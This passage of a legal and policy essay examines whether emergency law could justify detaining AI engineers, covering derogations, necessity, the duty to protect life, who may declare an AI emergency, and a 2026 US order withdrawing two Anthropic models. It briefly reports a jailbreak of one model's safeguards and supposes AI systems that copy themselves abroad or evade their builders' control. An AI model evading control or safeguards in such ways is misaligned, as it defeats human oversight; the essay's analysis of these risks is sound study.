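A government that has tried ordinary law and still wants to detain the engineers would have to derogate. The engineers' lawyers would object that nothing has happened yet. British judges considered almost the same objection after September 11, 2001.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009) arose from Britain's detention of foreigners whom the government believed were international terrorists. The government could not deport them, because they might be tortured at home, and it thought it lacked the admissible evidence to convict them. Two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it derogated from the right to liberty, and Parliament passed the necessary law in two weeks. The government eventually detained sixteen people without charge. Any of them could leave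 prison by agreeing to leave the country. Two of the eleven who later applied to the court had done so, one going to Morocco and the other to France.

In December 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted by eight to one that there was an emergency. Lord Hope admitted that no attack was known to be imminent. He distinguished the existing emergency, a serious threat, from the graver one that would arise if the threat were about to be carried out. He also recognized that the graver emergency might begin unnoticed, because terrorists give no warning.

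Lord Hoffmann disagreed. He believed that terrorists might well kill many people in Britain, but he thought that a threat to the life of the nation had to endanger its institutions or its existence as a civil community. In his view, the Spanish Armada and Nazi Germany had posed such a threat, but al-Qaeda did not. He wrote that the real threat "comes not from terrorism but from laws such as these".

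Lord Hoffmann's test is close to Walzer's and is the strictest reading of "the life of the nation" that any of the judges proposed. Human extinction would easily meet it, as would the loss of human control over government. Even under this test, someone arguing for a derogation over AI would have little trouble showing that the harm is grave enough, but would have difficulty showing that the danger is near enough and well enough established.

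The European Court helped him on the question of how near the danger had to be. It held that states do not have to "wait for disaster to strike", and that Britain could reasonably treat an attack as imminent because one might come at any time. It assessed the danger mainly on what the government knew in 2001, though it noted that the London bombings of July 2005 had shown it to be real. The judges found it striking that no other member state had derogated over al-Qaeda, but they left each government to make its own assessment.

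A disaster can therefore legally count as a threat to the life of the nation before it begins. But the British government could point to an organization that had just killed several thousand people and was trying to do so again, while a government worried about extinction from AI has no earlier case. It would have to rely on evidence about a particular system, because if general forecasts about AI were enough, they would justify an emergency in every country for as long as anyone builds AI.

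### Why the British detentions were unlawful

Eight judges accepted the British government's claim that there was an emergency, but seven of them held that the detentions were not a rational response to it. Some of the suspected terrorists were British, and the law left them free. It also let foreign suspects go abroad, where they could continue plotting. In 2009 the European Court agreed that the detentions were disproportionate and discriminated against foreigners.

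The European Court of Human Rights rejected the government's argument that the right to liberty itself allows a balance between one person's freedom and everyone else's safety. If a detention fits none of the listed grounds, the government cannot justify it by the public interest, however strong, and has to derogate openly.

Detaining the forty engineers could fail for the same reasons. If a rival company has people with the same knowledge and the government leaves them alone, the law does not address the danger. If the government detains only the foreign engineers, because voters mind less, it repeats the British mistake. If it frees any engineer who agrees to emigrate, the project may restart in another country. Without that option, though, the detentions are harsher, so the government would need better evidence that they were necessary.

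### The derogations over COVID-19

States have used the derogation clauses against a danger that nobody intended. In the spring of 2020, ten parties to the European Convention derogated over COVID-19: Albania, Armenia, Estonia, Georgia, Latvia, Moldova, North Macedonia, Romania, San Marino and Serbia. Latvia was the first, in mid-March, before anyone there had died of the disease. It did not have to speculate about the danger, because the virus had already killed more than a thousand people in Italy. A government can derogate before a disaster reaches its own country, but derogating before the disaster has happened anywhere would go further.

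Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain did not derogate during the Covid-19 pandemic, although they closed schools and businesses and restricted when people could leave home. They relied on ordinary limitations on rights, an approach the UN Human Rights Committee encouraged in a statement of April 2020.

Cristian Terheş, a Romanian member of the European Parliament, complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Romania's 52-day lockdown had amounted to detention. The Court disagreed in 2021, because he could go out for a range of reasons and nobody was watching him individually. Romania therefore did not need its derogation to answer his complaint. The same reasoning might cover an order that engineers stay away from a laboratory, but it would not cover locking them in a cell.

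The legal scholar Alan Greene argued at the time that states ought to derogate. He feared that if governments justified lockdowns under the ordinary rules, judges would have to stretch those rules, and they would stay stretched after the pandemic. A derogation at least marks the measures as exceptional. This is a serious objection to handling AI through limitations alone, but it applies more to sweeping restrictions on daily life than to inspecting a few hundred data centers, which resembles the inspections governments already carry out at nuclear plants.

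### Necessity between states

A government might also break its promises to other countries. Suppose it has agreed in a trade treaty to sell AI chips abroad and in an investment treaty not to expropriate foreign companies. It then halts the sales and seizes a foreign-owned data center because it believes a catastrophe is coming. International law gives it a possible defense called necessity.

The usual statement of the defense is Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The state has to show that:

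- an essential interest faces a grave and imminent peril;
- breaking the obligation is the only way to protect that interest;
- the breach does not seriously harm an essential interest of the other states concerned or of the international community;
- the obligation does not itself rule out a plea of necessity;
- the state did not contribute to the situation.

The Commission's example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters, and began to spill oil. Britain tried milder measures first. After salvage attempts failed, and with oil already coming ashore, it bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. Other countries did not protest.

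A state defending its AI controls cannot plead necessity to excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, such as the ban on torture or aggressive war. The plea probably cannot replace a derogation either, since governments would then have little reason to meet the conditions that human rights treaties set for derogating. Even if the plea succeeds, the state may still have to compensate other states for their losses.

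These limits create difficulties for the military part of the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues base it on the right of self-defense in the UN Charter. But that right covers defense against an armed attack, and a foreign company that trains an AI system has not attacked anyone. Countries that join the treaty could agree in advance not to treat a strike on their data centers as aggression, but their agreement would not bind countries that stay out. The draft also requires attackers to minimize harm to civilians only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". This is looser than the laws of war, which forbid an attack that would do excessive harm to civilians even if the mission requires it.

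### Distant but certain perils

In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), the International Court of Justice examined how near a peril must be to support a plea of necessity. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube, but Hungary stopped work on its part in 1989. It pleaded necessity, saying that the dams would damage wetlands and endanger Budapest's drinking water.

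The judges accepted that protecting the environment can be an essential interest. They also held that a peril many years away can count as imminent if it is already established to be "certain and inevitable". This gives some support to the last-chance test, because a state need not wait for a distant disaster to come close.

Hungary lost, however. The judges thought the dangers it described were too uncertain in 1989, and that fearing a possible peril is not enough. Hungary also had other options, such as treating the river water before people drank it.

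By this standard, a government that puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10 percent within twenty years could not justify a derogation, because it thinks extinction probably won't happen in that time. The judgment is less clear about dangers that are near but uncertain. The Commission's commentary on Article 25 allows some uncertainty about the future if the evidence available at the time clearly establishes the peril. A ship drifting toward rocks is in peril even if half of such ships miss them. So a 50 percent chance of catastrophe might be enough if the catastrophe would come next week, but probably not if it would come in 2050.

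### States that helped to create the danger

The judges also said that even if there had been a state of necessity, Hungary could not rely on it because it had helped to bring it about. Hungary had first asked to slow the project down and then to speed it up. Three months after the second request it suspended work, and it later abandoned the project.

This rule could exclude the countries with the most influence over AI. China announced in 2017 that it meant to become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The American government subtitled its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race" and promised to remove regulations that slowed companies down. If either government later broke a treaty in order to prevent an AI catastrophe, other states could reply that it had itself encouraged the danger.

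The commentary requires a contribution to be substantial, not merely incidental. A tax credit for research probably wouldn't be enough, but a national project to build superintelligence first almost certainly would be. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) considers such a project in the United States and rates its risks of loss of control and of war as high. Between these extremes, much would depend on what the government knew. Tribunals hearing investors' claims against Argentina after its 2001 economic collapse disagreed about a similar question. The tribunal in *CMS v Argentina* (2005) found that the government's own policies had contributed substantially to the crisis, while the tribunal in *LG&E v Argentina* (2006) saw no serious evidence that they had.

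The rule still allows states to stop the danger, though it may seem perverse to deny the defense to those best placed to do so. In most cases, a government can shut down its own companies' projects without breaking a promise to another country, and where it does break one, it must pay compensation. The alternative would be hard to defend, because a state could profit from a race for years and then make its trading partners bear the cost of ending it.

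The human rights treaties do not bar a government from derogating in an emergency it created. This seems right, since people need protection regardless of who caused the danger. A court could still ask why the government needs to detain engineers whose work it was subsidizing a year earlier.

### The duty to protect life

The government's best argument may be that human rights law requires it to act, rather than merely permitting it to. States must protect people's lives as well as refrain from taking them, and a government that lets a company kill everyone has violated every person's right to life.

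Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that states have to protect people, as individuals, as communities and as a species, from being killed by AI. (Heather Alexander is not the Larry Alexander who criticized threshold deontology.) They cite the UN Human Rights Committee, which holds that states must take reasonable steps against foreseeable threats to life from private people and companies.

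The European Court has found states in breach of this duty over dangers that nobody intended. In 1991 experts warned the authorities in Istanbul that methane could explode at a rubbish dump next to a slum. The authorities did nothing effective, and in 1993 an explosion killed 39 people. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), the Court found that Turkey had violated the right to life, even though the experts had not known whether or when the dump would explode.

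*KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland* (2024) extended this kind of duty to a slower and much larger danger. An association of more than two thousand older Swiss women complained that their government was doing too little about climate change, which makes deadly heat waves more common. The Court ruled in their favor by sixteen votes to one. It held that the right to private and family life includes protection from serious effects of climate change on people's lives and health. Switzerland had not set a proper budget for its emissions and had missed an earlier target for cutting them.

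Citizens could bring a similar case about AI, arguing that their government knows of a danger to every life in the country and has no law that addresses it. The government would answer that climate scientists agree on the main facts and can measure the warming, while AI experts disagree enormously about the risk. That difference is real, but it may not be a sufficient defence, because the authorities in Istanbul also faced an uncertain danger and could have reduced it cheaply.

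In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the judges required targets, a timetable and laws to carry them out, but left Switzerland a wide choice of means. If citizens won a similar case over AI, the equivalent would be something like licensing, safety tests and an emergency plan. The evidence of a danger can be strong enough to oblige a government to inspect a laboratory but too weak to let it jail the staff.

The duty to protect life is also limited by other people's rights. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), a case about a teacher who became obsessed with a pupil and shot the boy and his father, the European Court held that the police must do what they reasonably can about a real and immediate risk to someone's life, but must respect the legal limits on arrests and searches. The police had lacked the evidence to charge or detain the teacher earlier, so the Court did not fault Britain for their not doing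 so. If the duty overrode those limits, it would leave no effective right to liberty, because the police can nearly always protect someone by detaining someone else.

*Two Grand Chamber Judgments Today* (ECHR Blog, 2009) notes that the Court awarded the men whom Britain detained after September 11 much less than usual because the government had a duty to protect the public and had acted in good faith. The three men held longest, each for more than three years, received 3,900 euros apiece, or a little over three euros a day.

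## Who may declare an AI emergency

Human rights law obliges states to protect life, but states act through people, and someone has to decide whether there is an emergency. The argument for jailing the forty engineers assumes that the government is entitled to make that decision itself. Philosophers were debating this assumption long before diplomats wrote the first derogation clause.

### Locke, Schmitt and the division of powers

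The English philosopher John Locke defended what he called prerogative in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). This is a ruler's power to act "for the public good, without the prescription of the law", and sometimes against the law. He thought legislatures are too large and slow to deal with every crisis and cannot foresee them all. If a house is on fire, for example, officials may have to pull down an innocent neighbor's house to stop the fire from spreading.

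Locke knew that rulers could abuse this power. He left it to the people to judge whether a ruler had used it for their good. If the ruler had not, and the people had no other remedy, they could "appeal to heaven", which in practice meant armed resistance. This check might work badly with AI, because people may never learn whether the danger was real, and may be unable to resist a government with sole control of very powerful AI.

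The German jurist Carl Schmitt opened *Political Theology* (1922) with the claim that the sovereign is "he who decides on the exception", meaning a danger so severe that the normal legal order cannot cope with it. No constitution can list every such danger in advance or specify what to do about it. Schmitt concluded that somebody must decide, and that the law cannot bind that person's decision. He joined the Nazi party in 1933 and in 1934 publicly defended Hitler's murder of political rivals.

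Schmitt was right that legislators cannot foresee every danger. In 1990 they could hardly have written sensible rules about AI systems that copy themselves. But that doesn't mean one person has to decide everything. In the Roman republic, the Senate asked a consul to appoint a dictator in a crisis, and the consul normally appointed someone other than himself, so the people who declared the emergency usually did not get the extra powers. In modern Germany, the government can ask for a "state of defense" if the country is attacked, but parliament decides whether there is one, and the Constitutional Court keeps working throughout.

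Schmitt would say that in a real crisis someone will brush aside the rules about who may declare an emergency, and that this person is the true sovereign. That may well happen, but predicting who will win a struggle for power doesn't show that the winner is entitled to act.

The decision to jail the engineers is also easy to divide among different people. It requires judging whether the engineers' system could cause a catastrophe, whether the danger is grave enough to override a right, and whether a particular engineer needs to be in jail.

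### Four tests for a declaring authority

Four qualities matter in anyone who makes these decisions:

- **Competence:** they can understand the evidence and notice when it is weak.
- **Accountability:** the people affected can demand reasons and remove them from office or overturn what they did.
- **No stake in the outcome:** they do not gain money, power or revenge from the answer.
- **Speed:** they can decide before it is too late.

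The people most competent to judge an AI emergency usually have a stake in the decision, because many of those who know most about advanced systems work for the companies that build them. How quickly someone must decide depends on the threat. Officials may have only hours if a system is copying itself onto outside computers, but a legislature has time to meet if a company needs six more months to train a system.

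| Candidate | Competence | Accountability | No stake in the outcome | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government | Fair, with good technical staff | To one country's voters | Poor, because the office gains power | Hours |
| Legislature | Poor without expert advice | Good within one country | Mixed | Weeks or months |
| Court | Good at testing evidence that others bring | Through published reasons and appeals | Good | Days to years |
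| UN Security Council | Poor without expert advice | Very indirect | Poor, because leading AI states have vetoes | Days, or never |
| Expert committee | Good | Poor | Depends on members' ties to companies | Days |
| Group of leading AI states | Good | Only to their own people, if at all | Very poor | Days if they have agreed on a procedure |
| AI company | Very good about its own systems | Mainly to its owners | Very poor | Minutes |
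| Private person | Varies widely | None until afterwards | Varies widely | Minutes |

No candidate authority does well on every test, so dividing the decision among several makes more sense than looking for a perfect one.

### The directive of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models. Officials said they feared that people would use the models for cyberattacks, not that the models would cause extinction. Nobody went to jail, and nobody formally declared an emergency. But the episode shows how a government may act when it believes that an AI system is dangerous and that it must respond quickly.

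Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday, June 9. They were the same model underneath. Fable was for the general public and had safeguards against hacking, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations that would use it to defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, and stressed that other companies' models worried him too. At least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according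 to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of June 12 differ. An official told Axios the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and mentioned a national security threat without explaining it.

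At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that immediately required it to have a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) notes that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

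The government published neither the letter nor its evidence, but Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it four days later. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, gave the fullest explanation on social media. He wrote that a trusted partner had demonstrated the jailbreak and that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The government may have had other reasons. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials were uneasy about how many organizations had access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of ties to China.

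Lutnick relied on export control law, under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. Before the letter became public, the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government had at least a plausible case. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks, so some of a model's answers might qualify.

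The published letter made the case look weaker. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users in a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, but restricted foreigners from every country. He also targeted the models themselves, not particular answers, but someone who types a question into Fable receives only a reply. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to this kind of remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if existing law already covered it.

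No court settled the matter. A legal technology company sued on June 23 to have the order struck down but dropped the suit once the models were available again, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a note from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company.

On June 26 the Commerce Department let a small group of American organizations use Mythos again, and on June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls. Access resumed the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to supply computing power for the government's own tests.

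### Whether the government was right

The best case for the government starts with Anthropic's own warnings. The company had repeatedly said that models of this class were too good at hacking for general release, and it thought the public could now have one because of Fable's safeguards. Then Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had good reason to keep quiet, reported that its researchers had got past those safeguards. Unlike an attack on a bank or a power grid, an eighteen-day shutdown of a model can be reversed. One official also told Politico, in a remark that IAPP quotes, that officials had spent hours begging the company to cooperate and had imposed the controls only when that failed.

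Most of the public technical evidence points the other way, although much of it comes from Anthropic, which had a great deal of money at stake. Amazon's researchers had used Fable to find several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with it. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. If they were right, withdrawing Fable did little to hinder attackers and took a useful tool away from defenders.

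The order also resembled Britain's detention of foreign terrorism suspects, which failed in court partly because it left British suspects free. As written, the order would have stopped a French hospital from using Fable to find flaws in its own software, while an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak. Everyone lost access only because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones.

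It was also unclear whether the officials were impartial. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the government had labeled the company a "supply chain risk". Rozenshtein notes that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the export order and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. An official told Axios that no other model was as capable as Mythos. That might justify treating Anthropic differently, but without published reasons, outsiders could not tell whether officials were acting on evidence or a grudge.

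Speed is therefore the only criterion that the Commerce Department clearly met. It had competent people available at its own Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Requiring Lutnick to get their written opinion within a day would have caused little delay and might have changed the outcome.

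Both sides accepted that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, and they disagreed mostly about who should judge the evidence and how. Days before the letter, Amodei had argued for this power, provided that the government relied on outside assessments and guarded against favoritism. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) repeats that the government should have it, under a transparent process set by statute.

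### Sanders's declaration and the bills in Congress

Under the National Emergencies Act, only the president can formally declare a national emergency, as Gioino explains. Senator Sanders therefore changed no law when he called AI a national emergency on December 2, 2026, and no vote followed his speech. Even a presidential declaration would not be enough to jail AI engineers who are American citizens, because a 1971 law forbids the federal government to detain citizens unless Congress has authorized it.

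Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that Sanders conceded the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he "would rather be safe than sorry". That would be a poor reason to suspend anyone's rights, because it applies to every danger, however unlikely. But Sanders was asking for a law, which is easier to justify this way. He compared AI companies to a restaurant that makes its customers sick, which any state would shut down. States do that under ordinary health laws, without declaring an emergency.

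Sanders's bill with Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would also work through ordinary law. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency, advised by a board of experts, has rules and a review process in place. Companies that broke the ban would face dissolution, and individuals up to 20 years in prison. The forty engineers could therefore go to jail for much longer than under an emergency order, but only after a trial.

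The definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some models on sale in 2026 arguably do that already, so an engineer might not know whether her work was a crime until the agency interpreted the definition. Another part of the definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is much closer to the danger Sanders described.

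Sanders's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September and had not moved by the time of his speech. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, however, and could veto it.

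Legislatures are slow, but they can decide in advance what an official may do in an emergency. In July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow them down or shut them off. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that in late November Lieu hoped to pass the bill before the new Congress met.

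A kill switch law would be a better foundation than export law, because Congress would have written it for the purpose. But its value would depend on the rules for using the switch. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier 2026) warns that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who may use the switch, what it would turn off, and when that would be justified.

### What officials could do in China and Britain

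*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The country's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery. A national standards committee has adapted these phases in guidelines for generative AI, which sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. The guidelines advise companies to monitor their models' inputs and outputs and to act quickly if something goes wrong.

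Most of these preparations are for events far smaller than extinction. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, an AI catastrophe could mean dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They think the early phases are underdeveloped, and recommend that the government require companies to say in advance which dangerous capabilities would trigger which safety measures. This would also make a later emergency claim easier to check, because officials could not choose the trigger to suit the company they wanted to stop.

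Under China's constitution, the standing committee of the national legislature can declare a full state of emergency for the whole country or an entire province, and the cabinet can declare one for parts of a province. But the Communist Party controls both bodies, so neither can be relied on to oppose the other. People who lost their liberty by mistake would have little chance of removing the officials responsible.

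In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations in an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued in 2025 that the government needed powers designed for AI. It proposed letting ministers restrict public access to a model in an emergency and compel companies to share information. A minister would have roughly the power that Lutnick claimed, but under a statute that Parliament had already debated. The power to demand information matters at least as much, because it would let the government examine a system before deciding whether to stop it.

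### Courts

A court is a poor choice for declaring an emergency because judges have no department that watches for dangers and usually wait for someone to bring a case. The government can also withdraw an order before any judge rules on it, as it did in the suit over Anthropic's models a week after the company sued.

Courts are much better at deciding what may happen to a particular person. If officials want to detain an engineer, a judge who knows nothing about AI can still ask them what she knows, whether anyone else knows it, and why seizing her computer would not be enough. If the evidence is secret, the judge can examine it in private. Once she is detained, a judge can hold a first hearing within a day or two, which is fast enough for almost any danger that would justify holding her.

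### International bodies

Human extinction would kill people everywhere, but a single government answers at most to its own citizens, which is a reason to look for an international authority. The UN Security Council is the most powerful one, because it can impose duties on every member state once it finds a threat to peace. It has interpreted such threats broadly. In September 2014 it declared the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, so it could presumably do the same for an AI system about to escape control.

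The United States and China, the leading AI powers, can each veto decisions of the UN Security Council. Each would probably veto a resolution declaring its own AI project an emergency. Their rivalry can also delay action against a danger they share. The Council did not pass its first resolution on COVID-19 until July 1, 2020, largely because the two countries disagreed about whether to mention the World Health Organization.

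At the WHO, a committee of outside experts examines the evidence and advises the director-general, who decides whether to declare a health emergency. In July 2022 nine of the committee's members opposed declaring an emergency over mpox and six supported it, but the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one. This did not endanger anyone's liberty, because a declaration leads only to recommendations, which governments may ignore.

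Experts can also be slow to declare an emergency. The WHO declared one over Ebola in August 2014, more than four months after Guinea reported the outbreak and after nearly a thousand people had died. Senior officials had worried about angering the affected countries and damaging their economies, according to internal documents the Associated Press later obtained.

A committee of AI experts would be even harder to keep independent than one of virologists. Virologists rarely profit if an epidemic continues, but many AI experts own shares in the companies they would have to judge, or hope to work for them. Governments could choose members from universities and public testing institutes and give them access to the systems. Such a committee would be well suited to finding, for example, that a system evaded its builders' control in three out of ten tests. It should not decide whether this justifies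 jailing anyone, because its members are unelected and the question is not technical.

The leading AI states could also decide among themselves, as they would under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. The United States and China have most of the relevant expertise and much of the computing power. But nearly four out of five people live in neither country, and each government has an interest in declaring emergencies over the other's AI projects but not its own. Their agreement would still be valuable evidence that an emergency exists. If the American government accepts that an American project has to stop, it is giving up something it wants, so other countries have more reason to believe it than when it objects to a Chinese project.

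### AI companies

The company that builds a dangerous system will often learn of the danger first. It can stop its own work at once without overriding anyone's rights, as Anthropic did when it postponed its next training run. But it is a bad judge of whether an emergency justifies going further, because it loses money if it declares its own system an emergency and may gain customers if it persuades the government to shut down a rival's.

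Companies are more useful for reporting evidence than for declaring an emergency. Amazon was right to report what its researchers had found, whether or not the finding was serious, and a law could require such reports. But officials who receive a report should have someone other than the company repeat the test, and should ask whether the company stands to gain.

### Private people and the necessity defense

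A private person who thinks the government is ignoring a catastrophe cannot declare an emergency. If she breaks the law to prevent the catastrophe, she may be able to plead necessity at trial. In American law, a defendant usually has to show that she faced an imminent harm, that she reasonably expected her act to prevent it, that she had no legal alternative, and that she caused less harm than she was trying to avoid. These conditions resemble the premises about the danger in the argument for jailing the engineers, but a judge and jury decide whether she met them.

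Protesters seldom succeed with the necessity defense. In *United States v Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court heard the case of people who had splashed fake blood around an Arizona tax office to protest American policy in El Salvador. The judges held that necessity is never a defense for breaking one law to protest a different law or policy. They reasoned that such a protest is unlikely to prevent the harm by itself, and that protesters can always appeal to Congress instead.

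Some state courts have been more willing to let defendants argue necessity. In 2016 Ken Ward, a climate activist, broke into a pipeline facility in Washington State and closed a valve to stop the flow of oil. An appeals court ordered a new trial in 2019 because the trial judge had not let him argue necessity to the jury, but it did not find that his action was justified.

AI protesters have tried to follow these examples. Members of Stop AI who were charged after blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco planned to argue in 2025 that the danger of extinction made their protest necessary. Ward's protest stopped some oil, but blocking a door for an afternoon does not prevent extinction, so the Stop AI members would lose under the reasoning in *Schoon*.

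A citizen who kidnapped the forty engineers would have a much weaker justification. She would be gravely harming people who had broken no law, on evidence nobody else had tested, when she could have taken it to the police, a journalist or a member of parliament. If they examined it and did nothing, that would be some reason to think she was mistaken. She might still be right, but so many people sincerely believe some disaster is coming that letting them all act on such beliefs would leave everyone unsafe.

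A technician on a night shift could be in a different position if she sees the company's AI system copying itself to computers abroad, cannot reach her manager, and cuts the power to the building. She has strong evidence and only minutes to act, and she damages property without hurting anyone. Like the hiker in the blizzard, she may well be justified. If she is wrong, the company can restart its machines and take her to court.

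## How emergency powers are abused and which safeguards work

A government that declares an emergency for no good reason can jail people for years and may not want to give up its new powers, whereas a technician who needlessly cuts the power loses her company a night's work. Researchers have counted how often emergency rule goes badly, but their figures are stronger evidence that emergencies and abuse occur together than that one causes the other.

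### Emergencies and democratic decline

Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode during a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so if a democracy's chance of eroding in a normal year were 4 percent, for example, its chance in a year with an emergency would be 7 percent.

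An earlier version of the study put the increase at 59 percent. The two researchers explain their method in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They took 54 cases of serious democratic decline from V-Dem, a Swedish institute that collects the judgments of more than 3,000 country experts, and adjusted for factors such as economic development and inequality. Democracy eventually collapsed in 86 percent of the cases where a serious decline coincided with a state of emergency.

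This evidence doesn't prove that the emergencies caused democracy to decline. After the failed coup of 2016, Turkey's President Erdoğan used emergency powers to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs, but he had already been tightening his control over the courts and the press for years. A leader who wants to dismantle a democracy has good reason to declare an emergency, so the decline may lead to the emergency. A coup attempt or an insurgency could also cause both the decline and the emergency.

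Emergencies that no politician could have caused can help separate these explanations. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz compared types of emergency in established democracies between 1973 and 2018. Democracy declined after emergencies over domestic, man-made events but not after those over natural disasters. If the powers alone did the damage, some decline should have followed natural disasters too. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* argues for a similar view, tentatively concluding that terrorism harms democracies mainly by speeding the growth of the state and poisoning politics, and that emergency powers are a less likely route.

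An AI emergency would be like a flood in that nobody intends the danger. In other ways it would be more like a coup attempt, because most people could not see the danger for themselves and the government would have particular people to blame.

Case studies show more clearly how governments use emergencies for other purposes. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of its five-country study describes Hungary, which has been under successive states of emergency since 2015, first over migration, then COVID-19, then the war in Ukraine. These emergencies often gave the government powers unrelated to the crisis. In South Korea, President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law on December 3, 2024, and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Enough members got inside to vote it down, and he lifted it within hours. The institute chose countries whose democracies had already deteriorated, so we can't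 infer from its study how many emergencies pass harmlessly.

### Whether more power saves more lives

Evidence from natural disasters weakens the argument that emergency powers are worth a risk to democracy because they save lives. Between 1990 and 2011, disasters killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the government more emergency powers, even after adjusting for the number of people affected and for national income. In this comparison of up to 122 countries, the power to suspend rights was the one most closely linked to deaths.

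The link between emergency powers and deaths held whether or not the government declared an emergency, which suggests that the powers themselves may not have caused the deaths. Perhaps governments that want sweeping powers also neglect flood defenses and building codes. Still, the figures don't support the idea that a government needs to suspend rights to save people.

Many governments also ignore the rules they have. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, by Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, examined 853 declarations and classed 115 of them, or 13 percent, as unlawful. Unlawful declarations were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters. Among emergencies over domestic events, they were also more common where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring an emergency. A lawful declaration can still be unnecessary, so 13 percent is not an estimate of how many emergencies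 were false alarms.

In the United States, the main problem is that emergencies don't end. More than forty national emergencies were in force in 2025. President Carter declared the oldest in November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, and every president since has renewed it. Most of these emergencies support sanctions against foreigners and have little effect on Americans' daily lives. But in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers*, 2026), the law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin warn that many American emergency powers have become "near-blank checks" for the president.

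### What states do after they derogate

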